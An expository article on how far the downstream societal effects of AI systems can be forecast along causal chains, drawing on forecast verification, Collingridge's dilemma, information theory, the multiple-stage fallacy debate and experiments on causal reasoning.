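# How Far Down a Chain of Consequences the Societal Impacts of AI Can Be Usefully Anticipated

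## What it means to anticipate a consequence

The societal impacts of an artificial intelligence system are the changes it causes in people's lives, institutions and markets, including changes for people who never use it. Some changes result directly from use, and these can cause further changes. A program that writes software affects the programmers who use it, then perhaps the firms that employ them, then perhaps students deciding whether to study programming. Governments and AI companies would like to foresee such effects before a system goes on sale. It is an open question how many steps ahead they can usefully do this, and much of the evidence comes from outside AI.

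Efforts to anticipate side effects predate today's AI. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 barred American agencies from proceeding with a programme until they had studied its side effects. Black (1971), in *Technology Assessment*, welcomed the idea but questioned how much hope there was of predicting a programme's unplanned results when the planned ones often failed to appear as expected.

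For AI, the corresponding document is the pre-deployment impact assessment, a written judgment of what a system may do to people and society. The company that built the system usually writes it, drawing on its safety, policy and legal staff and sometimes on outside testers. A hospital or public agency that plans to use someone else's system may write its own. Some of these assessments are required by law and others by company policy. Part of the assessment simply describes the system. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) described AI products to its participants along the lines of ISO 42005, an international guideline, covering intended function and users, context of use, known limitations and deployment environment. A competent engineer can supply all of that, but it is harder to anticipate how the system will affect people who don't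 use it, at some future date.

### One chain, four links

Suppose a company releases a model that writes and repairs computer code. One chain of consequences might run like this:

1. Firms give the model the small tasks that junior programmers used to do.
2. Those firms hire fewer juniors.
3. Some years later, fewer people have the experience to work as senior engineers.
4. The quality of software changes, or the wages of senior engineers do.

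The chain is hypothetical, though economists have begun to look for its early steps in hiring data. Each numbered line adds one link, a single cause-and-effect step, and the number is the effect's causal order. The firms' use of the model is a first-order effect, the drop in junior hiring is second-order, and the change in quality or wages is fourth-order.

The number of steps in a chain depends on how finely one divides the events. Between adopting the model and hiring fewer juniors, for example, a manager revises a budget and a recruiter withdraws an advertisement. Including those steps makes the chain longer, though the events are the same. Causal order is therefore meaningful within one map of consequences, but comparing it across maps drawn by different people is unreliable.

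Older writers also used "second-order" differently. Black used it for any unwanted by-product, no matter how few steps away. One of Black's examples was the New England mill dam, which had a direct and easily anticipated effect on people using the water downstream. Black called this effect second-order because nobody built the dam to produce it, though it is first-order if we count the links in the chain. An effect can be hard to foresee because nobody intended it or because it is many steps away, and a claim that "second-order effects are unpredictable" may rest on either reason.

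### Steps and years

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and learning the outcome. In the coding chain, higher-order consequences have longer horizons. Firms can adopt a model in weeks, hiring shifts over a budget year or two, and a shortage of senior engineers might take most of a decade to appear. In many real chains, the horizon does not increase with order in this way.

The rise in computer memory prices is a third-order effect of AI, and it arrived in under a year. AI companies buy huge quantities of an advanced type called high-bandwidth memory, so chipmakers shift production to it, and ordinary memory becomes scarce and more expensive. A Hong Kong shop manager interviewed for AFP's *AI keeps consumer prices high in ‘RAMaggedon’ chip crunch* (2026) said that 16 gigabytes of memory, which once cost HK$300 to HK$400, now cost HK$1,500 after a series of increases that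 had begun the previous September. Prices of laptops and smartphones, one link further down the chain, were also rising.

Financial markets can react even faster. On a Friday in early 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched plug-ins that automate legal, sales and data-analysis work. By the following Tuesday, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns a large legal database, had fallen by nearly 18%. Some investors named the plug-ins as the main cause, but a sell-off was already under way, so the size of their effect is uncertain. Investors acted on a distant consequence they expected, without waiting for law firms to cancel subscriptions. An effect several links away can therefore move prices before it happens, or even if it never happens.

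Asbestos shows the reverse, because its harm takes decades to appear but is only one link on a map of social consequences. A worker who breathes in the fibres may develop cancer decades later, with no market or institution in between. An AI counterpart might be a programmer who leaves all debugging to a model and finds ten years later that they have lost the skill.

Researchers easily conflate the number of steps in a causal chain with the time it spans. Fröhling and colleagues start from the premise that human judgment degrades over longer horizons, but their procedure, a structured brainstorm known as the futures wheel, adds causal steps, not years. Participants list "immediate" consequences (a word that covers both few steps and little time), then the consequences of those, then wider systemic ones. Findings about the wheel's outer ring are evidence about causal order and don't show how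 well people foresee 2040.

### Naming, estimating, deciding

Anticipating a consequence can mean naming it in advance, such as by saying that coding models might reduce the supply of senior engineers. It can also mean estimating the consequence by attaching a probability, or a size and a date. And it can mean using foresight to change a decision, so that a developer, a regulator or a university does something it would not otherwise have done. A method can do well at one of these and badly at the others.

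Naming a consequence is the easiest way to anticipate it, and it makes forecasters look more skilled than they are. The last line of the coding chain, "wages change", would be correct whether senior engineers' pay rose or fell, and either could happen: scarcity could push it up, or a model that also learns to do senior work could push it down. Long lists have the same flaw. A list of two hundred possible effects of a coding model will almost certainly contain some that occur. *Forecast verification*, a meteorologists' online guide to checking forecasts, points out that a forecaster can raise the share of events caught simply by forecasting "yes" more often, which is why it counts false alarms too.

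The study by Fröhling and colleagues shows the difference between naming consequences and estimating their likelihood. For each of four AI products, language models acting as brainstorm participants produced between 86 and 110 consequences, which were condensed into 27 to 47 distinct risks. Human experts came up with fewer risks, and typically less systemic ones, but raters judged the experts' risks more likely. No one has yet compared those ratings with events. Still, the choice of source would depend on whether a person wanted breadth or a short list of probable harms.

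An accurate forecast can also miss a consequence. A statistical model of job advertisements might predict next year's junior vacancies very well, but however accurate it was, it would not reveal the shortage of senior engineers unless somebody had thought to look for it.

Weather forecasters have long distinguished a forecast's accuracy from its usefulness for decisions. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) describes three ways a forecast can be good: consistency, the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes; quality, the match between the forecast and the event; and value, the benefit to someone making a decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but hardly any value. Conversely, a model that predicts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots would score poorly on most standard measures, yet may be very useful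 to a forecaster drafting a public warning.

A forecast also has value only if someone can act on it. *Predictability past predictability present* makes this point about weather forecasts, whose worth depends on the ability to take mitigating action as well as on the information they contain. A developer with no idea whether the odds of a senior shortage are 5% or 50% can still pay for a yearly survey of junior hiring, because the survey is cheap and useful at either figure. Murphy's consistency matters too, because an employee assessing a product that the company hopes to launch next month has reasons to write something milder than what they think.

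### How to score an estimate

Where forecasters state probabilities, other people can mark them. The usual mark for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over *N* forecasts:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that a certain firm will cut its intake of junior programmers within a year. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the firm makes the cut and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the firm makes the cut and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Someone who gives ten forecasts of 90% and is right nine times averages (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09.

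Whether 0.09 is a good score depends on how hard the questions were. Forecast skill is accuracy relative to a simple baseline. Meteorologists mostly use two baselines, "no change" from the latest observation and the event's long-run frequency (its base rate). With the Brier score (BS), skill is 1 − BS / BS<sub>baseline</sub>. Zero means the forecast was no better than the baseline, and a negative number means it was worse.

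Suppose 30 out of 100 firms cut junior hiring. One forecaster knows only the 30% base rate. A second identifies 40 firms at higher risk, and 24 of them cut junior hiring, as do 6 of the other 60. A third identifies the same 40 firms but says they are all certain to cut and the other 60 are certain not to.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 30% for every firm | 0.21 | 0 |
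| Sorts the firms | 60% for 40 firms, 10% for 60 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Sorts them, claims certainty | 100% for 40 firms, 0% for 60 | 0.22 | −0.05 |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The base-rate forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because the stated probability and the observed frequency are both 30%. But that forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The second forecaster has both calibration and resolution. The third sorts the firms as well as the second, but is so poorly calibrated as to do worse than the base-rate forecaster, who knows nothing about any individual firm.

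Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easy way to separate the effects of calibration and sorting on the score. Replacing the third forecaster's probabilities with the frequencies that occurred improves the score from 0.22 to 0.15, so poor calibration worsened it by 0.07. The corrected forecasts beat the base rate's score of 0.21 by 0.06, which is the value of the sorting. Overconfidence therefore worsened the score by more than knowledge improved it. An assessor who writes that firms "will hire fewer juniors", without giving a probability, takes the same risk.

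The Brier score can make forecasts of rare catastrophes look skillful when they aren't. If an event strikes one firm in a thousand, a forecaster who always says 0% scores 0.001, which is close to the perfect score of 0 but reflects no skill. *Forecast verification* warns about this and adds that the rarer the event, the more cases are needed to get a stable skill score. Societal consequences seldom provide enough cases. An economy-wide shortage of senior engineers, for example, can be forecast and checked only once, so a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance and saw nothing happen may just have been unlucky.

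### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a skilled forecast can come too late to be of use. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a society has the most influence over a technology early on, when it knows too little about the harms to justify using that influence. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". On the day the coding model comes out, its developer can restrict it, reprice it or hold it back, but has no data on hiring. Ten years later, payroll records would plainly show the missing engineers, but firms would already have organized their work around such models.

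The dilemma concerns time and entrenchment more than the number of links in the chain. The memory shortage was several steps down its chain and became obvious within months, but it was still hard to fix. Samsung's finance chief expected shortages to deepen in 2027 and last through 2028.

Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge's main advice was to prefer decisions that people can correct, rather than to rely on better prediction. He recommended three things: keeping several technical options open, favouring choices whose errors come to light quickly, and keeping down the "control cost", which is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. Decisions that are easier to correct require less foresight. For example, a company that serves a model from its own computers can withdraw it, so it mainly needs to know what to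 watch for. If it instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot recall them and has to get much more right in advance.

Collingridge also described how forecasts can bring about what they predict. Energy planners assumed high growth in demand as a precaution and built enough supply to meet it. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply, and demand grew. Something similar could happen in the coding chain. If students hear often enough that junior programmers have no future, fewer will study programming, and the shortage of senior engineers will arrive partly because people predicted it. A forecaster who predicted the shortage would then get an excellent Brier score, even with little understanding of the model.

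Some critics whom Genus and Stirling discuss object to the dilemma's simple division into early and late, since technology and society shape each other throughout and there are chances to intervene in the middle. Genus and Stirling themselves object that Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in it, but never explained how to identify them in advance. Identifying them gets harder with every link in the chain. For example, the people at the far end of the coding chain are teenagers who have not yet chosen a career, whom nobody thinks to consult about a programming tool.

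## Theory: why foresight fades along a chain, and when it does not

An assessor who traces five links from a product to a social effect may have good reason to trust every one of them. Suppose each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier links have held. The probability that the whole chain comes true is the product:

$$0.8^5 = 0.33$$

The odds are therefore about two to one against the whole chain holding. If each link had a 90% chance of holding, the chain would have a 59% chance, and at 50% per link it would have a 3% chance.

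That is the probability of one path, but several paths may lead to the same outcome. Coding models could make senior engineers scarce by leading firms to hire fewer juniors, by discouraging students from studying programming, or by doing so much of the juniors' work that they never learn the trade. If two independent five-link chains lead to the shortage, the probability that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.67² = 55%. With three chains, it is 70%.

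Real chains are rarely independent. All three probably need firms to adopt the model. If they share that link, at 80%, and their other four links are independent, the chance that at least one chain holds is 64% instead of 70%. Adding more chains that share the link could not raise that chance above 80%.

Extra routes also make it harder to say what AI contributed. Suppose the shortage already has a 55% chance of happening because of causes unrelated to AI, such as a wave of retirements, and the coding model raises that to 70%. A forecaster can be fairly confident of a shortage, but the model accounts for only 15 percentage points of that probability.

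### How much the start reveals about the end

So far, each link either holds or breaks. But many social effects are matters of degree, such as how heavily firms use a model and how far hiring then falls. A correlation better describes the links between such effects. It is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall together in exact proportion.

Consider a simple linear chain of four variables: use of the model, junior hiring, the supply of experienced engineers, and their pay. Each depends only on the one before it, plus some unrelated noise. If neighbours correlate at 0.7 (ignoring plus and minus signs) and all four variables are on the same standard scale, each is 0.7 times the previous one plus noise. Substituting one equation into the next gives

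$$X_4 = 0.7^3 X_1 + \text{noise} = 0.34\,X_1 + \text{noise}$$

So the first and fourth variables correlate at 0.34. The share of variation that one variable explains in another is the square of their correlation, so the first explains about 12% of the variation in the fourth. The other 88% comes from noise that entered at the three links. Somebody who waits until the supply of experienced engineers is known can explain 49% of the variation in pay. These results are sensitive to the strength of the links. If neighbouring variables correlated at 0.9, the first would still explain 53% of the variation in the fourth.

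Information theory has a more general version of this, which does not need the relationships to be linear. The mutual information of two quantities, written *I*(*A*;*B*), is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For a chain *U* → *X* → *Y*, in which *U* affects *Y* only through *X*, the data processing inequality is

$$I(U;Y) \leq I(U;X)$$

No later step can hold more information about the start than an earlier step did. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so a forecaster cannot learn more from the start about a later step than about an earlier one, however good the analysis.

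If the links are noisy, each one loses some information. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey ways to bound η, the largest fraction of information that can get through a link. For a yes-or-no message that flips with probability δ, η is (1 − 2δ)². An error rate of 15% makes η 0.49, the square of the 0.7 correlation in the linear chain. If the message starts with one bit of information, 0.39 bits remain after one link, 0.18 after two and 0.09 after three. Someone reading the message after the third link would be right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

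Two noisy copies taken directly from the source can retain up to 2η − η², or 74%, of the information, while two such links in a row retain at most η², or 24%. Polyanskiy and Wu derive these limits by supposing that each point in the network disappears with probability 1 − η. The fraction of information retained is at most the probability that some path from start to end survives, so the calculation is the same as for converging chains of consequences.

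In *The Telephone Theorem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that the amount of information about the start of a chain can only fall or stay level at each step. Because it cannot go below zero, it must approach some limit, and far enough along the chain hardly any more is lost. Over a very long chain, information therefore either passes from step to step almost perfectly or vanishes. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon erase the details of where each molecule began, but the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume carry over.

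Information can survive a long chain if each step makes several copies of it. Wentworth imagines cutting two pieces of string to match the length of an original, then two to match each of those, and so on, with a small random error in every cut. Errors accumulate in each individual string, but after any number of generations the average length is still as accurate as a single cut made directly from the original. One reader of the post thought the mathematics close to tautological and had no idea how to find such conserved quantities in general systems.

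That is a serious limitation for anyone studying society. The nearest social equivalent may be simple accounting. An engineer with fifteen years' experience in 2041 must have started by 2026, and no later event can change that, although employers might stop requiring that much experience.

### Ends that are easier to foresee than paths

The data processing inequality limits how much knowing the start of a chain can improve a forecast of its end beyond the base rate, but the end can still be predictable from the base rate alone. An outcome that happens 95% of the time whatever a developer does is easy to forecast, but nobody can learn anything about the product from that forecast. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes downstream consequences as "diffuse and systemic", which makes them hard to characterise with confidence. Diffuse causes can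 still make an outcome likely, even when nobody can trace which of them produced it.

Feedback that pulls a system back towards its old state has a similar effect. If half of any disturbance disappears each year, an 8% rise in engineers' pay shrinks to 0.25% after five years. A forecaster who had predicted an initial rise of 4% would by then be off by only 0.125 percentage points. In the coding chain, high pay might draw students back into programming, but they would take years to qualify. Too many might enrol in the meantime, so the correction could overshoot and produce a glut.

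Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two accounts of how AI might gradually disempower people, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. Jedlička thinks people would notice, organise and resist, and so change the course of events. The supporting cases are historical analogies, which Jedlička calls mainly heuristic. They are a good reason to add branches to the scenarios, but they don't show whether resistance would be strong enough.

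Reinforcing feedback makes the end of a chain harder to foresee, because chance events early on can decide it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites work by Ensign and colleagues on software that directs police patrols. Officers sent to an area observe more crime there, the software learns from those observations, and it sends still more officers. This cycle can keep escalating even if the observations accurately reflect the crime rate wherever police patrol. Thresholds also make the end harder to foresee, because a small change can be enough to cross one. In one of Großmann's examples, a small hacking group gives up on an unfamiliar system, but a little permissible help from an AI model, such as explaining the system's architecture and reading its logs, makes the attack feasible. Forecasting a distant effect therefore requires knowing which kind of feedback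 dominates, and that may be as uncertain as any single link.

Slow variables, which cannot change much within the forecast's horizon, are more dependable. Examples are the age structure of a population and the stock of power stations. The people who will turn 22 in 2040 are already eight years old, so it is fairly safe to forecast how many could enter the workforce that year, but not how many will choose programming. This advantage shrinks as the horizon lengthens, regardless of the number of links in the chain.

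Some risks become more certain with time. If a harmful event has the same probability *f* in each of *T* independent periods, the probability that it happens at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

This is 1 minus the probability that the failure never happens. A failure with a 1% chance each year has about a 10% chance of happening within ten years and a 39% chance within fifty, an increase that people tend to underestimate. The forecaster still cannot tell which year it will happen. *T* can also be the number of uses. Großmann warns that very small failure rates matter when people use a system millions of times. If a coding model inserts a severe security flaw once in a million changes to a program, the chance of at least one flaw is 63% after a million changes and over 99% after five million.

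The formula can overstate the risk when *f* is itself uncertain. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, which the formula converts to a 39% probability over fifty years, but the correct probability is 32%, and it will never exceed 50% however long the period. The years are no longer independent, because each year without a failure is evidence that the failure cannot happen. The formula also covers only the first occurrence of the failure, so forecasting its consequences requires multiplying by the probabilities of the links that follow.

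### The dispute over multiplying stages

In experiments, people overrate the probability that several events will all happen, particularly when the events make a good story. Forecasters can try to correct for this by multiplying the probabilities of the stages, but the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that this regularly produces estimates that are far too low. He says forecasters do not adjust the probabilities of later stages for the success of earlier ones, and they leave out other routes to the result. They also favour middling probabilities, so they can make almost any outcome look impossible by listing enough stages.

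Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that in August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, from "Free-for-all" to "Endgame", and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance of nomination at about 75%, and Trump went on to win it.

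The win by itself proves little, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence, and a small invented model shows how it could arise. Suppose there was a one-in-three chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass any stage with 90% probability, and otherwise Trump was a weak one, who would pass with 30% probability. Judged separately, every stage is a 50% proposition, just as Silver supposed. But the probability of passing all six is

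$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.9^6) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.3^6) = 0.18$$

That is more than ten times Silver's product. After four successes, Trump is almost certainly a strong candidate, and the chance of passing the last two stages is 79%, close to the markets' figure. The stages are correlated because the same hidden fact affects all of them.

Yudkowsky did not think omitted routes were critical to Silver's error, though Arbital notes that Trump gathered enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. The sixth hurdle was therefore unnecessary.

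The example does not refute the advocates of multiplication either. In the invented model, somebody who saw that each stage was a coin toss and gave Trump an even chance overall would have badly overestimated his chances. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes Silver's later judgment that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Six equal stages produce an overall probability of 10% to 15% if each has a probability of roughly 68% to 73%. Setting each stage about 20 points too low, an error few people would notice, had cut the final answer to a fifth of its proper size or less.

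Silver's forecast had other problems besides multiplication. Silver admitted that it had no real statistical model behind it. Sam Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agreed and added that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, after Yudkowsky attacked his use of the method to estimate whether cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages going well. For example, he thought simulating a person's brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would have cheap computers. He conceded that it is hard to imagine having already been surprised several times, but thought that listing stages still helps people avoid overoptimistic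 plans. Businesses use the same method to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, and Kaufman says it works much better than guessing the total. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

Website sales are a favourable case for forecasting because a business can count how many people pass each stage. A developer predicting the social effects of a new model has no such counts for the later links.

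Even when the probabilities are conditional, multiplying them can give too low an answer if some stages aren't necessary. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, an essay from 2023, multiplied estimates between 16% and 95% and arrived at 0.4%. A critic compared this to claiming that the sum of five random quantities has a 1/32 chance of being above average because all five must be above average. The right answer is one half, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. Similarly, unexpectedly good software might make up for expensive computers. The essay's two writers replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. That is a fair answer to a complaint about correlation, but it doesn't settle whether every stage was necessary, although the critic conceded that the essay discusses whether software could be much better than the brain.

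*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse mistake, in which a long list of alternative routes can make an outcome look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 65%. If the true chance of each is 3%, the correct figure is 26%. An assessor who wants to alarm or reassure readers can raise the estimate by listing more routes or lower it by listing more stages.

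Neither side has compared the two kinds of error across a large set of forecasts, and Kaufman ended by asking for more examples. The arithmetic is not in doubt. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the probability of one path to an outcome, but the outcome's total probability includes every other path to it. Hardly anyone can list them all, so it makes sense to compare the estimate with a base rate, where one exists.

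### Merton's sources of surprise

This arithmetic covers only the links that somebody has thought of. In his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why people overlook the others. He distinguished unanticipated consequences from undesirable ones, since some surprises are welcome.

The most obvious source of unforeseen consequences is ignorance. Merton did not think ignorance was always a failing, because finding out takes time and energy that people may need for something else. Another source is error, often the assumption that what worked before will work again. A developer whose last three models caused no trouble in the job market may assume that the fourth won't either.

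Merton called a third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the intended result so much that they do not consider what else might follow. The fourth is basic values, where people act because they believe the act is right and do not consider its further consequences. Merton took his example from Max Weber's account of Protestantism, in which believers worked hard and lived frugally out of religious duty, and so accumulated the wealth that undermined their frugality.

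Of these four, only ignorance clearly gets worse with each link. The others can hide even a first-order effect. A company a week from launch may overlook an effect of its product on its own users. Shortening the chain would not help in that case, but asking someone with no stake in the launch might.

### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

Merton's final source was prediction itself. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would grow poorer. Socialists spread his prediction and workers organised, which slowed the process. Merton later described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. As Jedlička retells it, customers who believe a bank is about to fail withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound.

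Some simple algebra shows the difficulty for a forecaster. Suppose the shortage of senior engineers has an 80% chance of happening if nobody predicts it. Students hear forecasts of scarcity and good pay, and enrol. For every 10 points of probability in the published forecast *p*, the true probability *q* falls by 6 points:

$$q = 0.8 - 0.6p$$

If a forecaster publishes 80%, the true figure falls to 32%. The only forecast that remains correct after publication is 50%, where *p* and *q* are equal. To find it, the forecaster has to know how strongly students respond, which is a separate forecasting problem. A forecast of a bank run might have two correct answers, one low and one high, because people who believed either one would act in ways that made it true.

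Researchers have not solved this for AI. *Social Physics* (2026), a research manifesto, says that models of social tipping points still have to address the "reflexivity problem", in which predictions change behaviour. Großmann adds that using AI may change people's values, including those by which they later judge it. An assessor could therefore correctly predict what a system will do and still be wrong about whether people will object.

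Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an abrupt social upheaval, a "social singularity", whether or not the technology arrives, but gives no probability for this.

Self-defeating forecasts also distort accuracy scores. In the example of the engineers, the forecaster who publishes 80% can expect a Brier score of about 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, even though the warning cut the risk by 48 points. The forecaster could instead publish conditional forecasts, such as 80% if enrolment stays at its present level and a lower figure if it rises. Only one of those conditions will occur, so nobody can check the forecast for the other.

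## Experiments on reasoning through several causal steps

A chain of events cannot be more likely than its last event, because whenever the whole chain happens, the last event happens too. People often judge the chain to be more likely. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who named this mistake the conjunction fallacy, looked for it in forecasts in 1982. They asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the chances of various events in 1983. For one question, half the students estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

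Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them working analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension at 0.47%. Mentioning a dramatic rise in oil prices had a smaller effect, raising the estimated chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption from 0.22% to 0.36%.

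Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the results don't show which estimate was further from the truth. The invasion may have made the scenario look too likely, but people who read only about the suspension may also have rated it too low because they couldn't think of a cause. With the coding chain, people may likewise overestimate the probability of a detailed story about how AI leads to a shortage of senior engineers, or underestimate the probability of a shortage when they are given no cause.

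A causal link between two events seems to explain much of people's tendency to judge both together more probable than one alone. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In another group, for whom the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the error. The proposed explanation is that people find it natural to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and this higher figure raises their estimate for the two together. Similarly, people can easily believe that engineers will become scarce if firms stop training juniors, and forget that firms may not stop.

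Small changes in wording greatly reduced errors. In a version of the health survey that asked for percentages, 65% of students made the error of giving a higher figure for older men with heart attacks than for all men with heart attacks. The error rate fell to 31% when students first had to estimate the percentage of men over 55. It was 25% when the question concerned "100 participants" instead of percentages, and 11% with both changes. Training also helped. Among advanced students who had taken statistics, 28% made the error on the original question.

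Gigerenzer (1991), a psychologist and prominent critic of this research, argued that many such errors disappear when people think about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. The 25% result gives his argument some support, though a quarter of the students still got it wrong. Tversky and Kahneman also acknowledged that they had built their problems to provoke errors, so the rates don't show how common the fallacy is in everyday judgment. Assessors would find it hard to think in frequencies, because nobody has a hundred comparable economies in which to picture a shortage of engineers. They can still estimate each link before the whole chain, which is the easiest of these remedies.

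### Spelling out the possibilities

Describing an outcome in more detail can also correct an estimate that was too low. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which holds that the judged probability of an outcome depends on how someone describes it. Listing its components, or "unpacking" it, usually raises the total estimate. Stanford students estimated that 58% of deaths had natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%, closer to the true figure, about 92%.

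But unpacking also raised the estimate for unnatural deaths, from 32% to 53%, when the true figure was about 8%. The technique raises estimates whether or not they were too low. Dividing "harm to the job market" into ten kinds of harm would probably raise an assessor's estimate too, so a base rate is again a useful check.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who imagine scenarios tend to judge an outcome reached by a sequence of likely steps, such as a plan's success, as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as its failure. A company assessing its own coding model could easily make this mistake, because the intended benefit fits into one coherent story. The possible harms are many and unrelated, and the assessment may give only one line to "something else goes wrong".

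### Connecting the two ends of a chain

People can combine short causal statements fairly easily, even when the links are of different kinds. In an example from *Causal reasoning with forces*, sanding causes dust and dust prevents adhesion, so people can infer that sanding prevents adhesion. But in *Causal networks or causal islands?* (2015), Johnson and Ahn found that for some chains, people accepted that A causes B and that B causes C, but not that A causes C. They proposed that people keep some mechanisms in separate "islands" of knowledge and don't connect events on different islands.

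The coding chain runs from software to company budgets to teenagers' career choices, subjects that different people usually study. If the island theory applies, people may underestimate how likely such a chain is, or never think of it. The evidence for this is indirect, because people can deny that A causes C without thinking C is improbable. For example, someone might blame employers rather than the model for a shortage of engineers and still expect the shortage.

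The wording of a single link also matters. Orth, Mondorf and Plank (2026) note that people judging a statement of the form "if A, then B" respond both to how probable B is given A and to whether A seems relevant to B.

Adding intermediate steps can strengthen belief if the steps explain how a cause works. *Causal Mechanisms* (Johnson and Ahn, 2017), a review, discusses a medical trial in which duct tape removed warts in 85% of cases, compared with 60% for freezing. Many people doubt the result until they hear that the tape irritates the skin, which stimulates the immune system, which attacks the virus. The review also describes an experiment in which people attributed a car accident to a driver more readily when told that he did not know how to drive than when told that he was much more likely than others to have accidents. Another group had rated the two statements as implying the same statistical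 association.

This reasoning makes sense for warts, because a trial has already shown an effect and the mechanism makes a fluke less plausible, but a forecaster has no such trial. Each step added to a forecast is one more thing that has to happen, yet it may make the forecast more convincing for the same reason that a mechanism makes the duct tape more convincing.

Delay affects causal judgment separately from the number of steps. People are generally slower to connect events that are far apart in time, but Johnson and Ahn report that this depends on how long people expect the process to take. In one experiment, a ball rolled down a hidden ramp before the effect appeared. Participants who believed the ramp was shallow, and so expected the ball to roll slowly, were more willing to see a causal connection when the delay was longer. An assessor who knows why an effect should take ten years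 may therefore have no special trouble believing it.

People also infer direct causal links where only indirect ones exist. In *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, 30 participants tried to work out which changing quantities influenced which others. They classified 82% of the possible links correctly. But when X affected Z only through Y, they usually added a direct link from X to Z. They correctly left it out only 16% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This mistake makes a distant effect look too likely, because one route is counted as two. It can also make a remedy look weaker than it is. If coding models cause a shortage only by reducing junior hiring, subsidies for junior jobs could prevent it, but someone who also assumes a direct link would expect the subsidies to do less.

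### Feedback, delay and accumulation

The chains in these experiments run in one direction, whereas many social effects feed back on their causes. The management scholar John Sterman studied such feedback in the 1980s with a board game in which four players pass orders for beer from a shop back to a factory. Customer demand doubles once, early in the game, and then stays constant. Deliveries take several weeks, so players keep ordering before their earlier orders arrive, and stocks swing from shortage to glut. Many players blamed the swings on erratic customers, and teams' costs were about ten times the benchmark Sterman calculated for sensible ordering.

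The psychologist Dietrich Dörner found a similar pattern when people regulated the temperature of a simulated cold store with a dial that took time to have an effect. When nothing happened at once, many participants turned the dial further, overshot the target, and then turned it back too far.

People struggle to reason about accumulation even when there is no feedback. Sterman showed graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. Nearly all could find when the most people were entering, but fewer than half could say when the store was fullest, which is when departures overtake arrivals.

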